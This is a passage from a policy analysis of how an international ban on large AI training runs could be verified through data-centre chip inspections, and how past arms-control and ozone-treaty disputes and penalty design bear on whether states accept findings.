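Baker (2023), who later led the RAND study of six verification layers, is more optimistic. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* finds no known major failures in the strongest nuclear verification systems. Weaker earlier systems repeatedly missed undeclared sites, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections. The stronger systems' good record rests on few cases, since states are known to have attempted only a handful of serious violations under them.

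Baker argues that concerns about secrecy need not rule out AI inspections. Nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where they kept nuclear weapons. They also allowed inspectors near sensitive equipment. Before inspectors could check AI chips, someone would have to develop ways to examine the hardware without exposing data or software. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less.

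His other main recommendation is to start with a limited system that has the authority to expand. Nuclear inspectors began with research reactors and later covered all of a state's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers inspected medium-range missiles before long-range ones. This lesson seems safer because it does not depend on chips that both sides trust. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also treats full inspections as a long-term goal, because the IAEA's model inspection agreement came thirteen years after the agency was founded. It suggests restricting visits to the largest clusters and checking randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering.

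### Choosing the inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most detailed rules for a hostile inspection, reproduced in the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. The treaty organisation's Director-General picks the team from inspectors whom the organisation has designated for challenge inspections, and keeps it as small as the task allows. Nobody from the requesting or the inspected state may be on the team.

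If A and B were the two leading AI powers, this rule would exclude most people with experience of training frontier models. But the visit and much of the neutral body's work could be done without them.

B may send an observer, who can advise the team and call B's embassy throughout the visit. A decides how much of the site the observer sees. It would make sense to keep the observer in an office outside the server halls, like the low-security "Inspector Station" where the British team in Norway wrote its reports and compared photographs.

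Each state also needs a limited power to reject individual inspectors, because an inspector might be a spy or have worked for a competitor. If the list had 60 names and each state could strike out ten a year without giving reasons, at least 40 would remain. As with the analysts for disputed logs, states should make any objections before a dispute begins.

The inspectors' duty of confidentiality must continue after they go home. The chemical treaty's annex on confidential information is as binding as its articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. Inspectors may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant. Under the MIRI draft, everything goes unfiltered to the United States and China. This would undermine the duty of confidentiality, so a visit under that draft would need an exception to the rule.

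### From the notice to the gate

Under the chemical rules, A would have at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrived in the country. At a declared site, the team must reach the agreed boundary within another 24 hours, and the briefing may last at most three hours, so inspectors could enter about 39 hours after the notice. At an undeclared site, A could dispute the boundary and keep them out for up to 108 hours after their arrival, or five days after the notice, which is long enough to empty a small building.

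To prevent this, A has 12 hours from the team's arrival in the country to start recording the vehicles that leave the site. The inspectors take over when they reach the site and may search departing vehicles within agreed limits. But they may not search people, departing private cars, or anything that arrives. Those exceptions are riskier for data centres than for chemical weapons plants, because a driver could carry dozens of chips in the boot of a car. An AI agreement should also cover private cars and require arrivals to be recorded.

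At the briefing, A gives the team a map and names the areas it considers sensitive. The team then writes an inspection plan and shows it to A. The chemical treaty requires it to use the least intrusive methods that will work, and lets A protect its secrets in several ways:

- remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers
- limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain listed chemicals
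- let inspectors choose a set number of rooms or buildings instead of seeing them all
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain areas.

In return, A must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is irrelevant. It might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look in from the doorway. It may not use these rights to conceal a violation.

Two of the measures would need changes for a data centre. Logging off the computers would switch off what the team has come to examine. Covers would need a size limit, because a sheet over a row of 40 servers could hide the absence of 320 chips. A reasonable limit is two servers, or 16 chips, the number that the MIRI draft lets anyone keep unmonitored.

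### Inside the server halls

Each part of the visit gives the inspectors evidence but also exposes something else:

| Step | What they learn about compliance | What else they could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the gates | Whether chips leave or arrive | A's suppliers and staffing |
| Agreeing the plan | What A will let them examine | Where A does its most sensitive work |
| Counting chips | Whether the register is correct | How much computing A has to spare |
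| Checking cables and seals | Whether data can bypass the taps | Which cables an attacker should cut |
| Examining components | Whether someone altered them | Chip designs and leftover data |
| Interviewing staff | Who did what, and when | Whom to recruit as a spy |
| Writing the report | Which doubts remain | Patterns across many harmless facts |

To count the chips, the team would open about 90 randomly chosen servers, as calculated earlier, and compare each chip's serial number with the register. Scher and Thiergart suggest also comparing the building's power use with what the declared chips should draw, which might reveal undeclared chips. Labels are easy to fake, so a few chips should perform a timed calculation.

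CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests inspecting only a weapon's "verification zones", the parts that an AI must not control. A data centre could have similar zones around its racks and outgoing cables, with its offices closed to inspectors. At each cable tap, inspectors could use the seals from the Norwegian exercise, which contained glitter in a random pattern. Inspectors in that exercise photographed the pattern and later flicked between old and new pictures to spot a replaced seal. Before using these seals in the data centre, inspectors would need to test the glue on A's walls.

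**Laboratory work.** If a tap or chip looks suspicious, the team should pack and seal it while both sides watch. The team should do the same with a second one of the same type, which A can have tested. Disks should stay in the building because they may contain customers' data. A laboratory can look for added parts, but Baker and colleagues list checking a scanned chip against its design as an unsolved problem. Ansari cites an auditing framework whose highest level includes taking hardware samples apart, but its creators say this level is not yet feasible.

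The states also have to agree on who may reject the inspectors' equipment. FAS's *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* describes an American-British exercise in 2010 and 2011 in which the monitoring team did not expect to have to justify its checks on equipment, while the hosts expected an equal say. Each found the other uncooperative, and the hosts lost confidence in the monitors' sincerity. A written rule letting either side reject a device if it gives a reason and accepts a replacement would avoid most of this conflict.

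**Interviews.** Inspectors can check a maintenance record by asking two technicians separately about the same repair. Limiting the interviews to agreed topics would protect other secrets, but the inspectors would still learn the technicians' names and faces. Baker and colleagues mention better lie detection as a possible aid but warn that states could abuse it.

**Notes and disagreements.** In Norway, the hosts issued numbered notepads and read every page before it left the secure area. A could use such a check to remove evidence, so each deletion should leave a visible mark, and the original should go in a sealed envelope that only the head of the neutral body may open. When the team and A disagree about what they saw, both versions should go into the record the same day.

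The hosts in Norway also learned to be careful with answers that seem harmless on their own. The number of servers in a hall, its cooling capacity and its repair rate may each be safe to disclose, but together they could show how much computing A can mobilise in a crisis. The exercise's report suggests that hosts agree to requests only "in principle" until they have seen them all.

The chemical treaty allows 84 hours for the inspection, unless A agrees to more. The preliminary report is due within 72 hours of the team's return, and A receives a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection. A may mark confidential details for removal, but the treaty organisation decides whether to remove them. In the report, the inspectors must also assess A's cooperation and state whether they had enough access to do their job.

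### What a refusal or a delay should count as

A refusal cannot prove a violation, as Iraq's case confirms. Baker and colleagues describe two ways to treat a refusal. An agreement can include a presumption that a refusing state has broken the main rules, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or it can make the refusal itself a procedural breach.

The procedural breach is easier to establish, because nobody has to guess A's motives. But if A were hiding a banned model, it might gladly accept a reprimand for bad manners. It would be better to combine the breach with the rule that A must account for its chips:

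| What A does | How the agreement could count it |
|---|---|
| Covers a machine but offers another way to check it | Normal managed access |
| Covers a machine and offers no alternative | The chips that belong there count as unaccounted for |
| Misses a deadline | A breach of procedure, and the report states what A could have changed in that time |
| Refuses the visit | A breach of procedure, and every chip on the site counts as unaccounted for until inspectors enter |

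Some delays have innocent reasons. In the 2010 exercise, fire and explosives rules reduced the inspectors' time inside the building and disrupted their plans. A could ask for extra hours if the head of the team agreed that the danger was real. The inspectors would watch the gates in the meantime, so A could not use the delay to remove servers. It could still wipe disks, but it would then have to explain why it could not produce the data it had hashed.

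### Two possible reports

In one version of the visit, an inspector follows two neighbouring fibres and finds them crossed at a junction box, so the hashes from each link were recorded under the other link's number. All 40 failed logs came from these two links after the same maintenance shift. Once the team corrects the numbers, every log matches its hash, which could not happen by chance. An analyst might have found this remotely by comparing the logs with hashes from other links, but nobody had thought to try.

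The 90 sampled servers also contain the right chips, and two technicians give matching accounts of the maintenance. The report finds that crossed fibres caused the mismatches and that A's logs are intact. It also records that A's equipment detected the problem on the first day and that a technician dismissed the alarm. It does not rule out hidden chips elsewhere, because the team did not look there.

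In the other version, three of the 90 servers are empty. The team then opens all 1,250, checking about 15 an hour, day and night, to finish within the 84 hours. It finds 40 empty servers and 320 missing chips. A says it sent the chips for repair, but the contractor's receipts cover only 72. A asks the team to delete the contractor's name, but the team moves it to a confidential appendix instead. A also claims that inspectors misread 24 serial numbers, so the report gives both accounts and keeps the photographs.

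By the team's count, 248 chips remain unaccounted for. They would need about 117 days to reach the ban's threshold with 16-bit arithmetic, but only about 47 with faster 8-bit arithmetic. A banned run was therefore possible during the quarter, though the team cannot confirm that one took place. Its report lists the missing chips' serial numbers so inspectors can look for them at other sites.

Twelve of the 40 failed logs describe work on servers that are now empty. If the chips had already left when A recorded that work, A must have invented those logs. The team cannot tell whether it did, because A's gate records do not show when the chips left.

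## When states have accepted findings and when they have refused them

If inspectors report that 248 of State A's chips are missing, State A may accept the report, dispute it or ignore it. Other governments then have to decide whom to believe. Five past disputes, four from arms control and one from the treaty that protects the ozone layer, give some idea of what to expect.

Five cases are too few for statistics and are not a random sample. The arms control cases became major public disputes, whereas a violation that a state quietly corrected would have attracted little attention. The ozone treaty is included because states routinely accepted its findings, so its contrast with the other four cases is partly due to how the cases were chosen.

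### A radar in the wrong place

In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to build new early-warning radars only at the edge of their territory, facing outwards, because a radar in the interior could help guide missile defences. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Siberia.

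The Soviet Union did not deny that the radar existed, but said it would track objects in space, which the treaty permitted. It also accused the United States of breaking the treaty with new radars in Greenland and Britain. The superpowers argued about this in their Standing Consultative Commission, which had no neutral member to decide the matter. In 1985 President Reagan reported to Congress that the radar was a violation.

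In September 1987 the Soviet Union let three members of Congress walk around the unfinished radar building with aides and journalists. They took many photographs and doubted that the radar could direct a battle against incoming missiles. The visit did little to settle the legal question, which depended mainly on where the radar stood and which way it faced, and satellites had shown both four years earlier.

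A year later the United States said it could not conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons while the radar stood. In September 1989 the Soviet Union agreed unconditionally to dismantle it. The following month Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar had violated the treaty.

The main evidence had barely changed in six years. Mikhail Gorbachev had led the country for four of them while his government defended the radar, so a new leader alone doesn't explain the admission. By 1989 he wanted arms agreements more than he wanted the radar, and he could blame his predecessors for deciding to build it.

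### A missile that nobody could measure in a car park

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Its inspection rights expired in 2001, so the United States relied on its own intelligence when it publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014. It did not publicly name the missile, the 9M729, until late 2017, and Russia complained that the charge was too vague to answer.

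In November 2018 the US Director of National Intelligence, Dan Coats, explained the accusation in more detail. He said Russia had tested the missile from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, and then from a mobile launcher to shorter distances. The treaty allowed long test flights from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Together, the tests showed that Russia had a mobile ground-launched missile that could fly farther than the treaty allowed. Coats did not publish the tracking data.

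Russia said the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it displayed a launcher and a missile container near Moscow and invited foreign officers. The United States, Britain, France and Germany stayed away. American officials correctly argued that nobody could determine a missile's range by looking at it on the ground. To test the Russian figure, inspectors would have needed to measure the fuel and engine or observe flights. But by staying away, the United States lost a chance to ask for those measurements in front of witnesses.

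NATO had backed the accusation in December 2018, and the Netherlands said its own intelligence confirmed it. Most other governments had no way to check. Russia in turn accused the United States of having missile defence launchers in Romania that could also fire banned cruise missiles. The United States withdrew, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

The treaty's end hardly penalised Russia, which could now deploy the missile legally. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at his country. By Ukrainian accounts, one of the missiles flew over 1,200 kilometres. The public debate in 2019 lacked this sort of evidence, but it comes from a country at war with Russia.

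### Syria and two kinds of investigation

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, but reports of attacks continued. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the convention, sent fact-finding missions. A joint OPCW-United Nations body then blamed Syrian government forces for several attacks and the Islamic State group for others.

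After a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, the fact-finders judged the site too dangerous to visit and relied on interviews, medical evidence and samples that others had supplied. Russia objected to the lack of a site visit and to the handling of the samples. The criticism was reasonable, because investigators cannot fully vouch for a sample that one side in a war has handled. In November 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the joint body.

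OPCW inspectors reached Douma, Syria, about two weeks after an attack there in April 2018. They took samples and later examined two gas cylinders, but Syria and Russia rejected the results. Both governments said that opponents of the Syrian government had staged the attack, and they pointed to leaked documents in which OPCW staff disagreed with parts of the analysis. In 2023 an OPCW team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian helicopter had dropped both cylinders.

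The member states had created that team in June 2018, by 82 votes to 24, after the Russian veto. Syria refused to let it in, and Russia argued that only the Security Council could give an international body the power to assign blame. In April 2021 the member states voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office in the OPCW, but Syria still did not cooperate fully.

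President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. Two months later the new leaders received the OPCW's head in Damascus, and they later let its experts visit sites that Assad's government had never declared. Because they had fought Assad, the new leaders had no reason to protect his secrets, but they did have a reason to blame him. The documents and remains at those sites are therefore better evidence than the new government's opinion of the old findings.

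### Uranium at undeclared sites in Iran

The IAEA's inspectors found man-made uranium particles at places Iran had never declared as nuclear sites. Iran insisted that its declarations were complete. IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the resolution the agency's Board adopted on 12 June, names three such places. The agency had concluded that they belonged to an organised programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Iran kept material or heavily contaminated equipment at one of them, Turquzabad, until 2018. It then moved these items, and the agency doesn't know where.

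The Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate fully over these sites since 2019. It also found that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had gone into weapons, though it did not find that any had. The agency's statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council, but the Board put off deciding when to do so.

The vote was 19 to 3 with 11 abstentions, according to UN Geneva (2025). Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, as DW reported. Iran called the resolution political and announced a new site for enriching uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope needed for reactors and bombs.

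Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites. By the end of the month the agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation.

A year later, Iran's ambassador to the agency, Najafi (2026), argued in *Iran Statement at the IAEA Board of Governer* that the agency had never reported any diversion of nuclear material by Iran, although Iran had been inspected more than any other country. He said that the attackers had used the Board's resolutions to justify bombing sites under the agency's safeguards, and that the Board's resolution of November 2025 did not mention the bombing. He added that inspectors could not enter the damaged sites because the threats continued and there were no procedures for such a situation.

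The safety argument is strong for the period after the bombing. Once a state's enemies have bombed the sites it declared, it has reason to fear that revealing where it keeps its uranium will lead to another attack. But the June 2025 finding concerned conduct before the attacks. The agency had also said that it could not rule out a diversion, so the absence of a reported one does not show that none occurred.

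The strikes also left the agency knowing much less about Iran's enriched uranium. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the Director General's June report, estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% just before the attacks. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it, or 98%. A year later, the agency could not say how much Iran had or where it was.

### How the dispute over Iran spread to the Security Council

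Britain, France and Germany could also penalise Iran by restoring the UN sanctions lifted under the 2015 nuclear deal, which included a "snapback" procedure for this purpose. A complaint of a significant breach starts a 30-day period, after which the sanctions return automatically unless the Security Council votes to keep them lifted (UN News, 2025). The accused state's allies therefore can't protect it with a veto and have to win the vote.

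The three countries triggered the procedure in August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four votes, from Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia, with nine against and two abstentions, according to the United Nations. The United Nations' *UN / IRAN SANCTIONS VOTE* records that a week later the Council also voted down a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the relief by six months. The sanctions then returned.

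Russia and China do not accept that snapback restored the sanctions. They say that the procedure was invalid and that the sanctions ended for good on 18 October 2025, when the resolution behind the nuclear deal expired. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that, a year later, the committee that should oversee the sanctions had no chair and could not work. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed a one-year extension for the panel of experts that was supposed to monitor the sanctions, although 11 of the Council's 15 members voted for it. The two vetoes made it harder to find out who was breaking the sanctions, even though snapback had restored them on paper.

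Meanwhile, the Board returned to the case several times:

| Date | What the Board decided | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Iran is in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 20 November 2025 | Iran must report on its uranium and implement safeguards fully | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| 10 June 2026 | Iran has not remedied its non-compliance | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | The case goes to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

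In September 2025 the agency and Iran agreed in Cairo on procedures for returning to the sites. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that the Board's November resolution prompted Iran to formally cancel that agreement. The resolution asked for information that Iran already owed, some of which the agreement might have produced. It is unknown whether Iran would have kept its side of the agreement.

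The resolution of June 2026, also titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), again postponed the report to the Security Council. Three months later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany argued that waiting had not worked. In their statement, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (UK government, 2026), they said that each postponement had given Iran time to change course, but that Iran had allowed no inspections in the latest reporting period. The European Union also supported the referral to the Council. Its diplomatic service, the EEAS, called it a procedural step that the statute required.

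The Board sent the case to the Council almost 15 months after its finding. Iran's foreign ministry called the decision unlawful and said the supposed violations resulted from the attacks. It also noted that about a third of the Board had not supported the resolution (IntelliNews, *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council*, 2026). The referral imposes no sanctions by itself, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) considered new ones unlikely because Russia and China could veto them.

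Support on the Board grew from 19 votes to 23, so the bombing does not seem to have turned many members against the finding. But the Board's membership changes, so some of the increase may reflect who had a seat.

### Access to Iran's sites in late 2026

In February 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency saw regular traffic in satellite images of a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of its most highly enriched uranium. The images could not show what the vehicles were carrying, so the agency asked to visit. Iran replied the same day that the tunnels had come under illegal attack. On 28 February the United States and Israel began a second round of strikes.

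In June, a memorandum set out principles for ending the war. Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, expected inspections to go ahead. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power plant in September but visited no other sites, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In its November report, the agency acknowledged that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation and suggested a gradual return.

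Iran had declared 22 nuclear facilities. The agency counts 13 of them as unaffected by the strikes of June 2025, including three at Bushehr. Damage from the strikes therefore cannot explain the lack of visits to the other ten unaffected facilities, though fear of further attacks might.

The two sides had moved no closer by the Board's meeting on 19 November. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the four Western countries accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited Grossi's view that no technical reason kept inspectors out. Ambassador Najafi answered that blaming Iran for the interruption confused cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), by Iranian state media's PressTV. Ten days later Iran's nuclear chief said that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn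 the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

### Why states accept findings under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators. Its procedure for non-compliance works roughly like this:

1. Each state reports every year how much of each chemical it made, imported and exported.
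2. The treaty's secretariat compares the figures with the state's limits and asks about any excess.
3. If the answer does not resolve the matter, an Implementation Committee of ten member states discusses it with the government concerned and recommends a response.
4. The meeting of all the parties decides. It usually records the breach and a plan with yearly targets for returning to compliance.

A state can also report itself. In 1995 Russia and several other eastern European countries announced that they would miss the 1996 deadline for ending the use of CFCs. The parties supported international funding for Russia but tied it to progress reports and restricted Russian exports of the chemicals. Russia accepted the facts but objected to the restrictions, and the parties adopted the decision anyway. Foreign donors later helped pay to close the factories, and Russia stopped making CFCs around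 the end of 2000.

States usually have little to deny, because they report the figures themselves. Relying on these reports is also the procedure's weakness, since a state can report false figures or fail to notice illegal production.

In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of these chemicals, CFC-11, had been rising although states reported almost no production. Air measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. Undercover investigators from an environmental group had meanwhile found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11. China's government questioned whether the illegal production it had found could explain such large emissions, but it inspected factories and prosecuted offenders. By 2019 the emissions had fallen sharply.

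No foreign inspector had to enter a factory. But the suspects were private companies that broke Chinese law, so the government could act against them without admitting that it had cheated. Substitutes for CFC-11 were also easy to buy.

### On-site evidence did not decide the outcome

| Case | Evidence | Who made the finding | What the accused state stood to lose | Its response | Other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
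| Krasnoyarsk radar | Satellite images, then an informal visit | The United States | The radar and a new arms treaty | Denied it for six years, then admitted it | Had no formal role |
| 9M729 missile | Secret intelligence | The United States | A new missile, or the treaty | Denied it | NATO agreed, and many others could not check |
| Syria's chemical attacks | Samples and interviews, with some site visits | UN and OPCW investigators | Voting rights, and a defence against war crimes charges | Denied it until the government fell | Most voting states supported the penalty, but Russia opposed it |
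| Iran's undeclared uranium | Samples from site visits | The IAEA's Board, from its inspectors' work | Relief from sanctions, and secrecy about its nuclear material | Denied it and restricted access | Most of the Board agreed, but Russia and China opposed the finding |
| Montreal Protocol, routine cases | The state's own figures | The parties, on a committee's advice | Little, and it might receive help | Usually accepted it | Usually agreed |
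| CFC-11 in China | Air measurements and informants | Scientists and campaigners | Illegal business by private companies | Disputed the scale but acted | Asked for more monitoring |

Syria and Iran rejected findings against them that rested partly on site visits, while the Soviet Union eventually admitted a violation that satellites had found, and China acted on measurements taken outside its borders. Inspectors tend to go where the suspicion is serious and the accused state has much to lose, so on-site evidence appears in the hardest disputes. These cases therefore do not show that remote evidence is more persuasive. The Syrian cases allow the fairest comparison because they involved the same accused state and the same main ally, Russia. Russia had objected that inspectors did not visit the site. Once they had visited one, it dropped that objection and raised others.

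The consequences of admitting the violation fit the results better. Governments accepted findings when they had something to gain, as in 1989, or when they could blame someone else. In routine ozone cases, they had little to lose in the first place. Assad's government could not have admitted the attacks without inviting war crimes charges.

Alliances mattered most for what happened after a finding. Russia opposed every major vote against Syria and Iran and used its veto to end investigations or monitoring. Loyalty could also win support for a claim, as when most NATO members endorsed the one about the 9M729 without publishing any evidence of their own. However, alliances did not prevent majorities from forming. On-site evidence probably helped them form, because a government without satellites could read what the inspectors had found and how, but none of these cases can show how much it helped.

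A refusal also doesn't prove the finding was right. The Soviet Union rejected American claims about the 150-kiloton limit, and it was probably telling the truth.

### If State A rejects the inspectors' report

If State A is the United States or China, it can veto Security Council action without relying on an ally. B should expect A to reject the count of 248 missing chips if accepting it would mean giving up a valuable model or confessing to fraud. A might more readily accept a milder charge, such as that a contractor lost the chips. The treaty could make that easier by treating unaccounted-for chips as a separate breach, as suggested earlier.

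B could also try to base the dispute on A's own figures, as the Montreal Protocol does. If A's register lists 10,000 chips and its repair receipts account for 72 of the 320 missing, A has supplied most of the numbers. A can still contest what they mean, as the Soviet Union did with the radar.

The inspectors' photographs, the hashes and the serial numbers should be kept for many years, because a later government may have less reason to hide what happened. Syria's new leaders opened the old chemical weapons sites to inspectors about eight years after the Khan Shaykhun attack. In an AI case, access that late would not protect anyone from the model, but it could still establish who had told the truth.

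Bombing the data centre, which the MIRI draft permits as a last resort, would make even that harder. In Iran, the strikes left the agency unable to account for uranium that its inspectors had almost completely verified. An attack on A's building could destroy the disks and chips that might show whether a banned run took place, and A could cite the attack for years as its reason for keeping inspectors out.

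## How the design of penalties affects acceptance

The size of a penalty affects both whether a state cheats and whether it accepts a finding that it cheated. If the penalty for 248 missing chips is trivial, State A may decide that a secret training run is worth the risk, but if it is ruinous, A has a strong reason to dispute the inspectors' count.

### How likely is a penalty?

Aumann and Lindell, in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, developed the cryptographic model behind the deterrence rule in Cankaya's draft. They design procedures that expose any attempt to cheat with at least a fixed probability. For example, one party prepares two encrypted copies of a calculation, and the other opens one at random to check it. A cheat who rigs one copy has a 50% chance of exposure. With ten copies, the chance rises to 90%. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*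 applies the idea to AI in the rule mentioned earlier, under which cheating does not pay if:

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > gain

In Aumann and Lindell's model, the procedure never accuses an innocent party, and the honest party learns who cheated but may be unable to convince anyone else. *Calling Out Cheaters* adds a certificate that nobody can forge and that an outsider, such as a judge, can check. According to *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015), the lack of such proof had kept the original model out of many practical settings. The hashes of A's 40 failed logs work rather like a certificate, because any government can see that the data does not match, though no certificate can show what the missing chips were computing.

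Between states, a penalty follows only if B detects the violation, enough governments accept a determination against A, and someone then applies the penalty. The rule becomes:

chance of detection × chance of an accepted determination × chance that the penalty follows × size of the penalty > gain

Suppose these chances are 0.95, 0.5 and 0.3. They are invented, but past disputes make low values for the last two plausible. Their product is about 0.14, so the penalty must cost A just over seven times what it hopes to gain. Improving one chance at a time gives:

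| Improvement | Combined chance of a penalty | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 7.0 |
| Detection becomes certain | 15% | 6.7 |
| Governments accept 80% of determinations | 23% | 4.4 |
| A penalty follows 60% of accepted determinations | 29% | 3.5 |

Even perfect sensors would barely help, because detection is already the strongest part of the chain.

The rule also assumes that A is never penalized when it complies. If honest faults caused an anomaly in 5% of quarters, as in the earlier example, and governments could not tell these faults from cheating, A would face a penalty in about 0.75% of quarters even if it complied. The penalty deters cheating only to the extent that cheating makes a penalty more likely, so it would have to be 7.4 times the gain from cheating.

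Reducing the gain from cheating is another way to deter A, and halving that gain also halves the penalty needed. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, a framework from 1989, accounts for the effect of inspections on both the value of cheating and the chance of detection. If inspections force A to use only a few hidden chips, A's model arrives later and is worth less. Scher and Thiergart suggest aiming for large delays, such as making a banned training run take over 100 times as long.

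### Why a heavier penalty can deter less

The size of a penalty also affects the chance that it will be imposed, so enormous penalties are not necessarily best, even though the formula seems to imply that they are. A would contest a finding harder and hand over less evidence if the penalty were ruinous. Other governments would want stronger proof, because a mistake would do more harm. The penalty may also hurt the states that apply it, since a trade embargo harms their own exporters.

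Suppose that a secret run is worth 10 units to A and that B has a 95% chance of detecting it:

| Penalty | Cost to A | Chance of an accepted determination | Chance that the penalty follows | Expected cost to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off some chips | 15 | 90% | 90% | 11.5 |
| Trade sanctions | 40 | 70% | 50% | 13.3 |
| Losing all AI chips | 100 | 40% | 20% | 7.6 |

Only the heaviest penalty fails to deter A. With other numbers it might succeed, because a large enough loss can deter even when it is unlikely. But an agreement can't simply raise the penalty to make up for weak enforcement if doing so weakens enforcement further.

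### Do states comply because they fear punishment?

Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection does not deter a state unless it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. He divided military responses into those that only restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement and those that go further. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, explains that Iklé expected little from restoration because a state that cheats gains if it escapes detection and, if caught, is no worse off than it would have been without the agreement. In the formula, restoration makes the penalty equal to the gain, which is too small to deter A if A has any chance of escaping the penalty.

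A punitive response also costs the injured state money and risks a new arms race, so Iklé doubted that governments would carry it through. Roberts supports this doubt with later evidence that Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states in Iraq's, because the cheating did not threaten them.

Roberts also points out that states have since created specialised bodies to handle violations and given the UN Security Council a larger role. He cites the American negotiator Robert Gallucci, who credited sanctions with helping to change North Korea's decisions in the 1990s. That example is less convincing now because North Korea later tested nuclear weapons.

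The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes think punishment is mostly the wrong response to breaches of agreements. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) describe the Chayeses' view, then criticise it, in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* The Chayeses argue that states generally keep their agreements with little enforcement, and that most breaches come from unclear rules, a lack of capacity, or social and economic changes beyond a government's control. They recommend better dispute procedures, technical and financial help, and more openness. They also distrust sanctions because only major powers can impose them, and because the two sides can keep retaliating against each other for years.

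The routine ozone cases support the Chayeses, because states usually accepted those findings and some received help. An AI agreement would produce similar problems. For example, a state might miscount a training run that crashed and restarted, or lack the staff to keep its chip register up to date.

Downs and his co-authors reply that high compliance may only show that states choose easy agreements. They compare this to a school orchestra that rehearses less without making more mistakes, because it has switched to easier pieces. They judge an agreement by its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway.

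In one model of a trade agreement, two states start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. If one cheats, the other raises its tariffs for a time. Two periods of punishment are enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut. As the cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so the punishment has to last longer. Even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

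Two arms treaties lend their argument some support. SALT II, a US-Soviet agreement with no provisions for enforcement, let each side increase its nuclear weapons by 50–70%. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s demanded more, and Japan deliberately cheated, building the battleship Yamato 95% heavier than announced. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew about.

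Downs and his co-authors also doubt that the Montreal Protocol was deep, citing research that most of the emissions cuts came before ratification. But the parties later agreed to end the use of CFCs, which was a much larger commitment. The nuclear arms treaties of the late 1980s and early 1990s are a harder case for their theory, because they required large cuts without provisions for enforcement. Downs and his co-authors answer that the Soviet system was collapsing, so the old arms race is a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaties, which may be right but can't be tested.

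How much enforcement an AI ban needs depends on what governments believe. If they expect the winner of the AI race to dominate the others, perhaps no treaty could punish cheating severely enough to deter it. Much weaker penalties would be enough if governments share MIRI's view of superintelligence.

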